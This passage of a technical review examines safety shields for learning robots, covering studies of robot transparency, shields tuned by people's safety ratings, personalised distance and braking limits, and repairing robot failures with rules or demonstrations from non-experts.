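A larger experiment comes close to supplying that group. To develop a questionnaire on robot transparency, Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots*, showed 322 people online a picture story about a robot on its way to a charging station. None of these people had asked the robot for anything. The researchers separately varied whether the robot's behaviour was explained, legible and predictable. Explanations had the largest effect, accounting for about 18% of the variation in transparency scores that the other factors left unexplained, compared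 with 8% for predictability and 3% for legibility. Explanations also did more than predictable behaviour to make people feel they could predict the robot.

But the two experiments differ in other ways too. One sentence can explain why a robot is heading for a charger, but a Q-learner sometimes moves at random, and an honest explanation of a random move doesn't help people guess the next one. People may also react differently to online pictures of a robot than to a robot in the same room. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a review of robots that adapt to individuals, describes an experiment in which people learned more from a personalised tutor when it was a robot in front of them than when it was a voice or an on-screen character.

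The explanations in the Naples study may also have let participants know that the robot was following their preference, which they could not do when the robot ignored it. Following the preference and explaining may therefore have scored well together more because the robot acknowledged the request than because it gave reasons. Testing a robot that followed the preference but only announced "I am keeping north, as you asked" would separate these possibilities.

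### How much 26 people can show

Comparing six pairs of versions on eleven measures makes 66 tests, and the paper mentions no correction for multiple comparisons. If the versions had no effect, about three of the 66 tests would have p-values below .05 by chance. The paper reports 28, so chance is a poor explanation for the whole pattern, even though the measures overlap. Chance could much more plausibly explain some of the weaker results.

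A mild correction divides .05 by the six pairings within each measure, which lowers the significance threshold to about .008. Of the 13 differences in the table between the robot with both features and the two that ignored the preference, 11 remain significant. Preference only no longer differs significantly from explanations only in legibility (.017) or from the plain learner in comfort (.036), and the combination's advantage over preference only in overall transparency (.036) is no longer significant either. Between the combination and preference only, only the difference in felt safety (.007) remains significant.

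Dividing the significance threshold by all 66 tests is stricter and leaves five results. The robot with both features still scores higher on transparency and sociability than the robot that only explained, and higher on comfort and on seeming alive than the plain learner. The robot that only followed the preference still scores higher on sociability than the one that only explained. The best-supported findings are therefore that people responded well to the combination and badly to a robot that explained itself while ignoring their request. The contribution of the preference by itself is the least certain.

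With only 26 participants, the lack of a detected difference between preference only and the plain learner is weak evidence that none exists. The researchers write that they chose this sample size to detect an effect of d = 0.25, a quarter of a standard deviation, with 85% power. A paired test would need about 145 people for that. With 26, it would detect an effect of that size only about one time in four, and it reaches 85% power only for effects of roughly 0.6. The stated d is probably a slip for f, the effect size used in analysis of variance, because 26 is about right for an analysis of four repeated ratings with f = 0.25. But the paper reports pairwise tests and no such analysis. Small samples also tend to exaggerate the differences they detect, because only large ones reach significance.

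Other irregularities matter less. The transparency score weights legibility by 0.385, predictability by 0.352 and expectability by 0.299. These weights should add up to 1 but add up to 1.036, so a robot rated 7 on everything would score 7.25. All three are too large by the same factor, so the ranking of the scores doesn't change, and neither do the tests, which depend on it. The paper also reports p < .001 for one safety comparison with a z of 3.019, which corresponds to p = .003. It gives .003 for the same z under expectability.

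Responses to the items on the HRIES disturbance scale were not consistent with each other. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency that researchers usually want above 0.7, was between 0.20 and 0.55. The researchers dropped the items "uncanny" and "weird", which raised alpha to between 0.74 and 0.78, and found no differences on the remaining items. But people might well call a robot weird if it turns round for no visible reason, so the null result is weak evidence about whether a preference shield makes an exploring robot less strange.

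The single questions are also a limitation. Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues argue that a single question gives unreliable data and cannot capture something as complex as transparency. They replace it with a 26-item questionnaire.

### From transparency to felt safety

The abstract also states that greater transparency leads people to see the robot as safer, more comfortable and more reliable. The experiment cannot establish this, because it varied preferences and explanations and measured everything else, including transparency, afterwards. People may feel safer with a robot because it goes where they want, whether or not they understand why it does so.

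The reported results also do not support the idea that one rating drives the others. The preference-only condition differed from the plain learner in comfort, with no reported difference in transparency. It differed from the explanations-only condition in transparency, with no reported difference in safety, comfort or reliability. With so few participants, these differences could be due to chance.

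Shielding may also explain some of the difference in felt safety. The paper mentions it only when describing the two versions that followed the preference. If the other two had no shield, they could run into obstacles while they explored, and people would have good reason to feel less safe with them. The comparison of learning speeds had the same weakness.

### Explaining what a shield did

Angelopoulos and colleagues kept the robot's explanations simple and left more sophisticated ones to future work. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues later developed a fuller method for explaining safety shields. A shield is usually a large table of permitted actions, with no reasons for its entries. Their method turns the table into small decision trees that a person can consult in stages.

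In their example, a vehicle at position 3 approaches an object at position 7, and the operator asks why it may not keep its speed. The first tree classifies the situation as critical (some actions are too risky) because the object is between 3 and 10 metres away. The second shows that braking is the only safe action because the distance is under 5 metres. If the operator then asks what would go wrong, a third tree shows the consequences. At its present speed the vehicle would next be at position 5, and from there it would hit the object within two steps even if it braked. The trees are several orders of magnitude smaller than the original shield, and the method needs only the model and the rule that the shield already uses. Rieder and colleagues have not yet tested it on users.

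The same method could explain why a robot refused to go north into an obstacle, but not the other kind of refusal in Preference Shielding, where north is safe but has a lower Q-value. An explanation for that refusal would have to come from the learner's estimates, and "east is currently worth 4.1 and north only 4.0" is unlikely to satisfy anyone, especially if the numbers change a minute later. An explanation based on the route, such as "going north first would take two more moves", would be more useful. But a Q-table stores only values, so the robot would need a model of the grid to work out the route.

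### Whether people notice

Later studies mostly concern other kinds of adaptation, but they help show whether a person can tell that a robot is following a wish. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) gives the clearest numbers, from a simulation study in which a person steers while a robot infers the goal and helps. With standard assistance, people could tell halfway through that the robot had understood their intention in only 38 of 100 trials. When the robot also chose its movements to reveal the goal it had inferred, this rose to 96 at a medium setting and 99 at a high one, and people needed to steer less. Similarly, a robot with a preference shield could choose, among equally good routes, the one that shows early on that it is following the preference.

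People also seem to notice failures more readily than successes. *Measuring transparency in intelligent robots* (Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of the questionnaire study, has one factor named "illegibility" because most of its items describe a failure to understand. The researchers suggest that people pay little attention to a robot that behaves as they expect. This would fit the Naples results, in which following a preference silently made little difference, but ignoring one while giving explanations stood out.

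Personalisation can be too slight for people to notice. In *The Impact of Gait Pattern Personalization* (2025), a pilot study of a robot that moves people's legs, the researchers doubted whether participants could tell a personalised walking pattern from a standard one. Getting used to the equipment seemed to matter more. The Naples participants also had time to get used to their robot over four runs. Randomising the order of the runs keeps this from favouring any one condition on average, but with 24 possible orders and 26 people, the effect may not have balanced out.

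Not everyone wants a robot that adapts. In the small pilot of *StretchBot* (2026), two of three participants preferred a scripted robot because it was smoother and more predictable, while the third found the adaptive one more attentive. The adaptive version interrupted people with extra prompts, which a preference chosen once in advance would avoid. In *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (2026), participants strongly preferred a robot that adapted its apology after a mistake, but in interviews they tied their trust to whether it had done the task. Similarly, of the seven measures in the table, the Naples versions differed least on reliability.

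How well people understand such a robot may differ from how well they feel they understand it. Gebellí, Garell and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Mental Models*, expect such a difference and recommend measuring both. The Naples ratings all measure felt understanding. To test actual understanding, an experimenter could stop the robot at a fork and ask people which way it will go. *xSRL* (2024) used similar questions about a simulated agent with a safety mechanism, asking people what it would do, why, and whether it would reach its goal safely.

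*ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) describes an experiment that checks whether people understand what a robot has learned about a preference. The robot shows two arrangements of objects and marks the one it believes the person prefers. Before continuing, the participant must either complete the sentence "The robot believes …" in their own words or answer "not sure".

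## A comfortable distance: shields adjusted by people's ratings

A comfortable distance is harder to state than a direction such as north. Few people know whether they would like a robot to pass at 1.2 metres or at 1.5, though they can tell when one has come too close. In *Human-Feedback Shield Synthesis for Perceived Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Marta, Pek and colleagues (2022) asked people to rate how safe examples of a robot's behaviour seemed, and used the ratings to set how cautious the shield is.

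These ratings measure perceived safety, or how safe people feel near a robot. Linard (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning and Human-Robot Interaction*, contrasts it with objective safety, which engineers can check by, for example, counting accidents with and without a new sensor. A robot that always brakes at the last moment may frighten everyone without ever touching anyone, and a trusting person may feel at ease beside a robot that could not stop in time. Two of the shield's designers, Jana Tumova and Iolanda Leite of KTH in Stockholm, started with different ideas of safety. In the university's article *Can we trust robots?* (2024), Tumova describes safety as something she can prove or disprove mathematically, while for Leite it may mean perceived safety.

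### Training inside, rating outside

A shield that treats the environment as an opponent, like that of Alshiekh and colleagues, has to allow for a passer-by who is trying to collide with the robot, so the robot might rarely enter a busy corridor. Marta and colleagues therefore drop this worst-case assumption and look for a policy that avoids undesired behaviour and is as cautious as people want it to be.

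The shield has one adjustable parameter, θ. For a robot that moves among people, θ is the minimum distance it must keep from them, and the shield removes actions that would break that limit. An inner loop trains a policy under the shield with the current θ. In an outer loop, people rate example runs of the trained policy on a scale from "very unsafe" through "fine" to "very safe", and these ratings are used to update θ. The two loops alternate until θ settles.

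The distance is a hard constraint within each round, but people can change it between rounds through their ratings. They don't have to specify a distance or watch the training, but every round requires more training and more ratings.

### From a rating to a number of metres

The lecture slides *Correcting learned robot policies with human feedback* (Pek, 2022) give the calculation. The method keeps two Gaussian distributions (bell curves), one for the current estimate of the shield's parameter and one for the value that people's ratings imply.

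The method converts ratings into numbers using the mean of the second curve. "Fine" becomes the mean, while "very unsafe" and "very safe" become values |H|σ/2 away on opposite sides of it, where |H| is the number of possible ratings and σ is the curve's standard deviation. In Pek's formula, "very unsafe" lowers the parameter, which suits a shield that caps something, such as engine power. For a minimum distance, the sign has to be reversed, because a frightened person wants a larger distance.

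Suppose there are five evenly spaced ratings, and the curve has a mean of 1.0 m and a standard deviation of 0.4 m. The largest shift is 5 × 0.4 / 2 = 1 m, so "very unsafe" counts as 2.0 m, "unsafe" as 1.5 m, "fine" as 1.0 m, "safe" as 0.5 m and "very safe" as 0 m. If one person answers "very unsafe", two answer "unsafe" and two answer "fine", the average is 1.4 m and the variance is 0.14. The method also sets a floor on the variance, so that the curve keeps some spread even when a few people happen to agree. With a floor of 0.16, the new curve has a mean of 1.4 m and a variance of 0.16.

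The method then draws n samples from this curve and uses them to update the estimate of the shield's parameter by Bayes' rule. If the old estimate has mean μ and variance s², and the samples have mean x̄ and variance σ², the new variance and mean are:

s²(new) = 1 / (n/σ² + 1/s²)

μ(new) = s²(new) × (μ/s² + n x̄/σ²)

Suppose the old estimate is 1.0 m with a variance of 0.04, and four samples average 1.4 m with a variance of 0.16. The old estimate has a weight of 1/0.04 = 25, and the samples together have a weight of 4/0.16 = 25. Because the weights are equal, the new mean is halfway, at 1.2 m. The new variance is 1/(25 + 25) = 0.02, half the old one.

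After each update, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the new estimated distribution differs from the previous one. The rounds continue until this divergence is small enough. In the example, it is about 0.60 after the first update. If the next two rounds produced the same samples, the estimate would move to 1.27 m and then 1.30 m, and the divergence would fall to 0.15 and then 0.06.

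This rule detects when the estimate has stopped moving, not whether people are satisfied. The variance shrinks every round regardless of how people answer, and an estimate with a small variance moves little. In the example, a threshold of 0.1 would end the process at 1.30 m, although the ratings still point to 1.4 m. It is therefore worth also asking people about the final behaviour.

The programmer should also choose n carefully, because it determines how much weight the ratings get. It counts samples drawn from the curve, not people. With 40 samples from the same five ratings, again averaging 1.4 m, the estimate would jump to 1.36 m with a variance below 0.004, as if 40 people had answered.

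### A lunar lander, then people

The first test used a standard benchmark in which a simulated spacecraft learns to land on the moon. "Safety" meant keeping the main engine at or below 85% of full power. The shield capped the engine's power at θ, and simulated raters supplied the feedback. Pek reports that θ converged to the best value and that the craft learned better with the shield than without one.

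The researchers then replaced 10%, 30% and 50% of the feedback with random answers. The parameter still converged, but needed more episodes. This is to be expected if the random answers are spread evenly over the scale, because they average out to "fine". With half the answers random, each round would still move the estimate in the right direction, but only about half as far. An error that all raters share, such as calling every robot safe out of politeness, would not average out, and more ratings would only make the estimate converge more tightly on the wrong value.

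The simulated raters also all agreed on a correct answer, 85%, whereas people who meet a robot in a corridor share no such number. Marta and colleagues then ran two user studies with a mobile robot that had to reach its goal without running into people, with the minimum distance as the parameter. They report that the method converged to policies that people perceived as safe. It could also collect feedback on several policies at once, which reduces the number of sessions.

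### Distance and braking for each person

A single distance limit doesn't account for how the robot approaches. A robot that approaches fast and stops abruptly at 1.2 m obeys the same limit as one that slows down gradually. The survey *Perceived Safety in Physical Human Robot Interaction* (2021) reports that speed, acceleration, distance and appearance interact, which makes it hard to give a guideline for any one of them.

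In *Increasing perceived safety in motion planning for human-drone interaction* (2023), van Waveren, Rudling and colleagues adjusted a flying drone's minimum distance from the person and its maximum deceleration. They used a control barrier function (CBF), a function of the robot's state that limits how fast the robot may approach the edge of its safe region.

When a drone flies straight at someone, the two parameters together limit its speed. At speed v and with a maximum deceleration a, it needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. If it must stop at distance D from the person and is now at distance d, its speed may be at most √(2a(d − D)). With D = 1 m and the drone 3 m away, a deceleration limit of 4 m/s² lets it approach at 4 m/s and brake hard, while a limit of 1 m/s² allows only 2 m/s. A person who dislikes sudden braking can therefore get a slower approach without changing the distance at which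 the drone stops.

In a within-subject study, where each of the 15 participants experienced every condition, Van Waveren and colleagues found that adjusting the drone to the individual improved its perceived safety. Rudling, one of the team, describes the learning in more detail in a master's thesis, *Adapting to Perceived Safety within Human-Drone Interaction* (2022). The method used Gaussian processes, which estimate a smooth function from a limited number of measurements, to learn which flight paths each person considered safe. Participants preferred their personalized path to two general ones.

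The comparison with general flights matters because people readily believe a robot has adapted when it has not. In *Exploring Human Preferences for Adapting Inappropriate Robot Navigation Behaviors* (2024), Zhou, Vroon and Kortuem had 12 people walk past a small wheeled robot and press a button whenever it behaved inappropriately. The button sent no signal to the operator steering the robot. Yet when participants reviewed the 139 incidents they had reported, they thought the robot had adapted its behaviour in 96 of them.

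A person can also set the parameters directly. Oechsner, Leusmann and colleagues (2025) had 48 people repeatedly adjust the speed and stopping distance of a robot that handed them objects of varying danger. Setting the values directly avoids converting words such as "unsafe" into metres, but the person has to be willing to try several settings.

### An average that suits nobody

The outer loop of Marta and colleagues averages over all the people who give ratings. Suppose half of them want the robot to stay 0.8 m away and the other half want 2.0 m. The average is 1.4 m, which is too close for one half and needlessly far for the other. The variance of the ratings, 0.36, reflects this disagreement, but the update treats it as uncertainty about the average. After 100 samples, the old estimate from the earlier example would move to 1.37 m, a distance nobody asked for, with a standard deviation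 of only 6 cm.

People differ in how often a robot bothers them and why. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, one participant reported only two incidents, both about acceleration, while two others reported 18 each. For two other participants, more than 65% of the complaints were about the robot blocking their way. All 12 participants had experience in design and met the robot in a laboratory, so people in a public building could well differ more.

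In *Integrating Perceptions*, Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi (2025) measured such differences with a personal parameter, ρ. To calculate their safety index, they subtract the robot's stopping distance and a minimum distance, such as 0.46 m, from the distance between person and robot. They divide the result by the difference between a comfortable distance, such as 3.7 m, and that minimum, then raise this fraction to the power ρ. When the robot is 2.08 m away and barely moving, the fraction is 0.5. A person with ρ = 1 gets an index of 0.5, a more cautious person with ρ = 2 gets 0.25, and a more relaxed person with ρ = 0.5 gets 0.71.

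The researchers ran a mock medical evacuation with 61 people, mostly students. A robot carried 31 of them as casualties, while the other 30 stood along the route as bystanders. Everyone experienced a slow autonomous robot (0.3 m/s), a fast one (0.75 m/s) and a remotely operated one (0.5 m/s), twice each. The researchers estimated each person's ρ afterwards from the ratings and sensor data, so it never influenced how the robot drove. The study therefore supports ρ as a description of people, but did not test whether a robot that used it would make them feel safer.

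The values of ρ fell into a small number of user types, which suggests a compromise between using one distance for everybody and collecting a long series of ratings from each newcomer. A robot could use the average for a person's type as the old estimate in the Bayesian update, then correct it with a few of that person's ratings. Someone would still have to assign the type. *Modeling Human-Drone Proxemics in an Augmented Reality Environment* found that gender and culture showed potential as predictors of how close people let a drone come. But a robot that set its distance by apparent gender or culture would be wrong about many individuals, and some would reasonably object.

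The same work models a person's comfortable distance as a "rubber bubble" whose radius varies with the direction of approach. A shield with a single radius must either use the largest radius in every direction or let the robot come too close from some directions.

Pandey and colleagues found that perceived safety also depended on whether someone was a bystander or a casualty, and that casualties felt less safe with repeated exposure, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. A distance learned from a person's first meeting with a robot may therefore be wrong by the tenth, and the Bayesian update adjusts slowly. If every round carries as much weight as in the worked example, the eleventh has a weight of one twelfth, so the estimate would increase by only 5 cm for a person who now wants 60 cm more. Adding a little variance back between rounds would keep the estimate responsive, but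 noisy ratings would also move it more.

In a shared corridor, the robot cannot always recognise the person in front of it, so it needs one distance to keep from everyone. The average preferred distance is a poor choice if feeling unsafe is worse than waiting a second longer for the robot to go round. If preferred distances are normally distributed with a mean of 1.4 m and a standard deviation of 0.4 m, a limit of 1.9 m would give about nine people in ten at least the distance they want. The robot would have to take longer detours, and it might not get through a narrow corridor at all.

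### What people want the robot to do instead

Distance may also be the wrong thing to adjust. Of the 139 incidents in the study by Zhou and colleagues, 59 were about blocking and 48 about acceleration. The remaining 32 fell into seven other types, including coming too close. When participants mentioned speed, they mostly objected that the robot was too slow or standing still. A shield that only enforces a minimum distance could make this worse, because a robot that isn't allowed to approach someone in a narrow passage may stop in the middle of it.

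When Zhou and colleagues asked what the robot should have done, participants most often wanted it to move away (60 of 148 answers) or to stop (37). People who were concerned about safety tended to want the robot to slow down, while people whose path it obstructed wanted it out of the way. A week later, the same participants rated 12 possible corrections for each of their own incidents. In most situations, they preferred the robot to move to the side and then stop.

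That answer, "move aside, then stop", could serve as the replacement action in a post-posed shield. A programmer choosing a safe fallback would probably pick "stop", which would leave this robot standing in people's way. Moving aside and then stopping takes several steps, so the shield would have to track which step comes next and check that there is room at the side.

Marta's later research has moved towards preferences with several parts. The doctoral thesis *Towards safe, aligned, and efficient reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Marta, 2025) includes the work on shields. In it, Marta argues that a single reward function cannot capture most human goals, and proposes learning several objectives from pairwise comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two behaviours. *FLoRA* (Marta, Holk and colleagues, 2025) uses a person's preferences to adapt the style of a trained robot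 while keeping it able to do its original task. These methods can express more than a minimum distance can, but they put the preference into the reward and so give up the hard constraint.

### When "very safe" brings the robot closer

Comfort ratings can raise or lower the minimum distance that the shield enforces. In the worked example, "very safe" counts as a wish for a minimum distance of 0 m. If all the raters gave that answer and the four samples averaged 0 m, the first update would cut the limit from 1.0 m to 0.5 m. A robot that drives at 1 m/s, takes 0.3 seconds to react and brakes at 1 m/s² needs 0.8 m to stop. The new limit would therefore let it drive too close to people to stop in time, even if the raters had only meant to praise it.

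The wording of the scale is part of the problem. The method is designed to produce behaviour that people rate "fine" and counts "very safe" as a sign of excessive caution, but participants may well think "very safe" is the best rating. Pandey and colleagues used a scale from "unsafe" to "overly safe", which makes it clearer that the top rating is a criticism.

People cannot see a robot's braking distance or the errors in its sensors, so better wording would not remove the danger. Linard warns of overtrust, when people trust a system beyond its capacity, and notes that survey answers do not always match behaviour. Simulated people are not a dependable basis for setting physical margins either. *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding* (2021) used simulated people to set its shield's parameters aggressively, so that the robot could reach its goal, and then tested it with 18 real users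 steering by keyboard. According to the paper, more conservative settings, tuned to data from real drivers, could ensure safety.

The simplest way to prevent people's ratings from bringing the robot unsafely close is to set two minimum distances and enforce the larger. Engineers set a physical minimum from the robot's speed, reaction time and brakes, and people's ratings set a comfort distance. If the physical minimum is 0.8 m, a comfort distance of 1.2 m keeps the robot at least 1.2 m away, while a comfort distance of 0.5 m leaves the limit at 0.8 m.

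Rudling follows a similar principle. A barrier function is meant to guarantee that the drone never hits the person, while the learned preferences adjust distance and braking. The braking limit needs its own upper bound, because if someone's ratings raised the permitted deceleration above what the motors can deliver, the calculation would let the drone approach too fast to stop in time.

In Pandey and colleagues' index, ρ cannot change the minimum distance of 0.46 m, because the fraction there is 0 and 0 raised to any positive power is still 0. A slow robot that had to keep the index at 0.25 or more would stay at least 2.08 m from a person with ρ = 2, 1.27 m from one with ρ = 1 and 0.66 m from one with ρ = 0.5. Even with the most relaxed person, it would stay farther away than the minimum. This protects people only if 0.46 m is enough for the particular robot, which is for its engineers to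 determine.

Personalised robots can also leave collision avoidance to a separate component. *CarryOn* (2026) combines personalised assistance with a shield that checks the robot's movements while it works. The researchers trained a robot to move a carrot with no obstacles present, then put an obstacle in its way. The robot finished the task without touching the obstacle in all 20 trials with the shield and in none of 20 without it.

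## Rules and demonstrations from people who do not program

A rating can adjust a limit that a programmer has already built into a shield, but it cannot add a new rule such as "never drive onto the carpet". To add one, a person has to tell the robot the rule or show it what to avoid. In *Correct Me If I'm Wrong*, van Waveren, Pek and colleagues (2022) tested whether people could supply such rules in words. When a simulated kitchen robot failed at a task, they asked online workers for a rule that would prevent the failure, built a shield from the answer and retrained the robot with the shield in place.

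### Three ways to repair a failure

The robot first learns its task in a training kitchen, then works in another kitchen that differs in one respect, such as having no tomato slices left. The method assumes that the robot can detect when it has failed. After a failure, the robot sends out a picture of the kitchen and a list of the steps it took, and asks how it could avoid the failure and finish the task in future. The researchers wrote the shields by hand from the answers and left automatic translation of sentences into constraints to later work.

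They used three types of shield. In the formulas below, δ(s, a) is the state reached by taking action a in state s, and D is the set of desired states, meaning those in which the robot has not failed.

Action refinement replaces an action that would fail with the person's correction c(s, a), which may consist of several actions:

refine(s, a) = a if δ(s, a) ∈ D, otherwise c(s, a)

In a kitchen without tomato slices, "fetch a tomato slice" becomes "fetch a tomato, then chop it".

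An alternative item swaps a missing object p for another object q:

alt(a⟨p⟩) = a⟨p⟩ if p is in the kitchen, otherwise a⟨q⟩

If the ketchup has run out, "fetch ketchup" becomes "fetch mayonnaise".

Forbidding an action removes it from the learner's choices in any state where it would lead to failure:

A_allowed(s) = { a ∈ A : δ(s, a) ∈ D }

Here A is the full set of actions. For example, a robot that gets stuck on carpet can no longer choose a move that ends on a carpeted tile.

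The shield that forbids actions is preemptive, while the refinement and substitution shields are post-posed. All three check only one move ahead and run only in states the robot visits, which avoids solving a game over all possible states. The refinement shield, however, checks the learner's action but executes the person's correction without checking where it leads.

### Retraining with a correct rule

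Van Waveren and colleagues tested one failure for each type of shield. The robot learned by Q-learning, made a random move one time in ten, and lost 0.04 in reward for every step. The table shows the learning results, the share of 28 online participants who understood each failure, and the share who gave a working rule.

| | Salad | Cake | Coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the kitchen | no tomato slices | no wheat flour | a carpeted tile |
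| Working rule | fetch a tomato and chop it | use almond flour | never move onto carpet |
| Retraining with the shield | about 30% faster than without | 104 episodes | 24 episodes |
| Retraining without it | succeeded, but more slowly | no reliable success in 500 episodes | never succeeded |
| Understood the failure | 79% | 71% | 82% |
| Gave a working rule | 71% | 61% | 61% |

The salad and cake results mostly show that a correct hint saves time. The shielded robot had the solution from the start, while the unshielded one had to find it by trial and error. In the salad task, the shield also combined fetching and chopping into one action and counted them as only one step, which probably made the solution easier to learn.

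The coffee task offers a fairer comparison. Without a shield, the robot kept ending up on the carpet, because moving there reduced its reward no more than any other step. With an added penalty of 1 for stepping onto carpet, the robot learned the task, but it needed 25% more episodes than with the shield, and its rewards fluctuated more during learning. Both robots had information about the carpet, so the difference comes from how they received it. Adding the penalty also required someone who could edit the reward function, whereas anyone could provide the rule.

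### When the rule is wrong

Some participants gave rules that did not work. For each task, only one of these rules used actions the robot could perform, and van Waveren and colleagues built a shield from it.

In the salad task, the wrong rule was to fetch a plate and then a tomato slice. There were still no tomato slices, so the second action failed and triggered the same correction in an endless loop. The wrong rule for the cake ended with fetching the missing wheat flour and caused the same kind of loop.

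The robot then learned to trigger the loop. A correction counted as one step however many actions it contained, and in the salad task it also ended the episode, so the penalty for asking for the missing slice was only 0.04. The penalty would have been 0.8 for twenty steps of unsuccessful exploration and 1 for delivering the wrong dish. Finishing the salad would have earned more than giving up, but the robot explored too little to learn this and settled on the action that set off the shield.

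The researchers prevented this by adding a large penalty for each correction. But an expert must again adjust the reward, and the penalty would also discourage the robot from using good corrections. Penalizing each action in a correction like any other action would remove the advantage of using corrections without singling them out. Van Waveren and colleagues also propose counting consecutive corrections, since a long run of them suggests that the rule is not working. The robot could then stop and ask someone else.

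The wrong rule in the coffee task was harder to detect. Someone had answered with a route of one tile down, one right and one up. When the robot was about to enter the carpet, the shield sent it along this route, which still led it onto the carpet. The shield then repeated the correction, which took the robot to the delivery point. Because three moves counted the same as one, the robot learned faster and earned more reward with this rule than with the correct one.

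But the route only works in that room. In a larger kitchen it could take the robot further from its goal, while "never move onto carpet" applies to any layout. People who have seen one failure in one room can easily give an answer that fits only that room, so high reward during retraining is not enough to show that a rule is good. Van Waveren and colleagues propose testing each new shield in a set of different scenarios.

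A program could also reject some bad rules before retraining by simulating each correction and discarding any that contains the failed action or ends in a failure state. This check would have caught all three wrong rules. *INPROVF* (2025) uses a related check when a language model repairs a robot's high-level controller. The model proposes a repair, receives feedback from a formal analysis and tries again. Experiments suggest that this feedback is critical to its performance. In a small factory example, the method took 92 seconds on average, compared with 144 for a purely formal one.

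### What 28 online workers could repair

The participants had little or no programming experience, and only nine had interacted with a robot before. An earlier round with 18 other people had led to clearer instructions and examples of rules. It had also led to an animation of the robot getting stuck, because a still picture had not made the carpet problem clear. For each task, participants explained in writing why the robot had failed and gave a rule to prevent the failure.

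Seventeen people understood all three failures and two understood none. Understanding a failure did not always lead to a working rule, especially in the coffee task, where 23 people understood the problem but only 17 solved it. The success rates of 71%, 61% and 61% average 64%, although the paper's discussion gives 67%, a difference of about two of the 84 answers.

After writing each rule, participants tried to build it from visual programming blocks, and even those whose written rules were correct had trouble. In *Leveraging Non-Experts and Formal Methods to Automatically Correct Robot Failures*, van Waveren (2022) describes an earlier study in which people generally managed to write simple rules with blocks after as little as a minute of instruction. One rule told the robot to make a cat go away if it blocked the path. But when a task needed more blocks, including more advanced ones, people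 found it more demanding and the system less usable.

Van Waveren and colleagues grouped the written rules by the words they shared, to test whether a robot could pick out the good answers by itself. This put 52 of the 55 correct answers in the right kind of group but only 18 of the 29 wrong ones, or 83% of answers overall. If a robot had accepted every rule in the "correct" groups, 11 of its 63 rules, about one in six, would have been wrong.

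Counting shared words also misses small words that reverse the meaning. On the researchers' scale, where 1 means identical, "move to the carpet" and "never move to the carpet" score 0.89, while two correct answers score 0.60 to 0.65 on average.

The researchers suggest majority voting as another filter. If each helper independently had a 61% chance of being right and all the wrong answers agreed, a majority of five would be right about 70% of the time. But wrong answers varied more than correct ones, so picking the most common answer should be right more often.

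Voting makes sense for failures that have a right answer, but less so for personal preferences. Online workers can suggest almond flour in place of wheat flour, but they don't know whether anyone in the house is allergic to almonds or dislikes the taste. Van Waveren's doctoral thesis, *Towards Automatically Correcting Robot Behavior Using Non-Expert Feedback*, distinguishes what a robot should do from how it should do it. A preference about how to do something, such as putting the coffee mug to the left of someone's chair, has to come from that person.

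Helpers also need to know what the robot can do. A person can suggest chopping a tomato only if they know that the robot has a whole tomato and can chop. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026) tested the effect of this knowledge by giving the same help requests to people with different amounts of information about the task. Those in the expert condition succeeded 76.2% of the time, and novices 47.9%. Letting people ask questions may help. In *Improving robot understanding using conversational AI* (2025), a small feasibility study, a robot began with "Error occurred" and gave more detail when asked, such as where to move an object it could not reach. Eight of ten participants resolved the error with one version of the dialogue, and five did with the other.

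### Showing the robot where the boundary lies

Some limits are hard to put into words. Few people could say how far a coffee cup can tilt before it worries them, or how many centimetres it should stay from their arm, but they can demonstrate both. In *Enhancing Safety in Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via Control Barrier Function Shielding*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) present SECURE, a system that learns a shield from such demonstrations.

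The person first guides the robot arm through the task by hand. These movements provide examples of safe states and also train the policy. The person then shows the robot "near-dangerous" states, which it would have to pass through before it could cause harm. For example, while the robot is stationary, they can hold their arm at a distance from the cup that already feels too close. This lets them provide examples without being injured and make the boundary as cautious as they like.

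From these examples, a neural network learns a control barrier function h, which should be positive in safe states and negative in near-dangerous ones. Yang and colleagues train it to minimise this loss:

L = Σ max(−h(s), 0) over safe states + Σ max(h(s), 0) over near-dangerous states

A state adds to the loss only if h has the wrong sign there. As in the study of personalised drone flights, the shield also limits how fast the robot may approach the boundary, here by restricting how quickly h may fall:

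[h(s′) − h(s)] / Δt + α(h(s)) ≥ 0

Here s′ is the next state, Δt is the length of a time step, and α is a function that increases with h and is zero when h is zero. If α(h) = h and a step lasts 0.1 seconds, h may fall by at most 0.05 when it is 0.5, by 0.01 when it is 0.1, and not at all when it is 0.

To choose an action, the shield samples a batch of actions from the policy and keeps those that meet this condition. If enough remain, it averages them, because the average should reflect the policy better than a random safe action would. But an average of safe actions can be unsafe. If some safe actions pass an arm on the left and others on the right, their average may point straight at the arm. The shield therefore checks the average and, if it is unsafe, picks the safe action closest to it.

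If too few of the sampled actions are safe, the shield samples from a wider range, extended mostly along the directions in which it has detected danger. With an obstacle straight ahead, it widens the range of forward and backward movements, so the new batch is more likely to include braking or reversing.

### How SECURE compared with plain imitation

Yang and colleagues compared SECURE with two methods that learn from demonstrations without a shield. Behaviour cloning trains a policy to copy the demonstrated action in each state. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) trains a policy alongside a second network, which is trained to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the demonstrator's, and rewards the policy for being hard to distinguish. Each cell gives the percentage of successful runs, followed by the percentage of dangerous ones.

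| | Behaviour cloning | AIRL | SECURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated car among 16 moving cars | 17.9 / 65.7 | 46.8 / 75.4 | 49.2 / 4.2 |
| Simulated arm pushing a tall block | 22.7 / 72.3 | 52.9 / 31.3 | 96.6 / 0 |
| Real arm cutting food near a person | 70 / 100 | 80 / 100 | 90 / 0 |

In the driving task, SECURE had far fewer dangerous runs than AIRL but reached its destination about as often. In the block task, it also succeeded much more often than AIRL, presumably because knocking the block over is unsafe and also ruins the task.

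The cutting test had ten runs per method, and the researchers gave the demonstrations themselves. With no dangerous runs in ten, the true rate of danger could still be as high as about one in four. The two baselines also did not use the near-dangerous examples, so the comparison does not separate the value of that extra information from the value of the shield.

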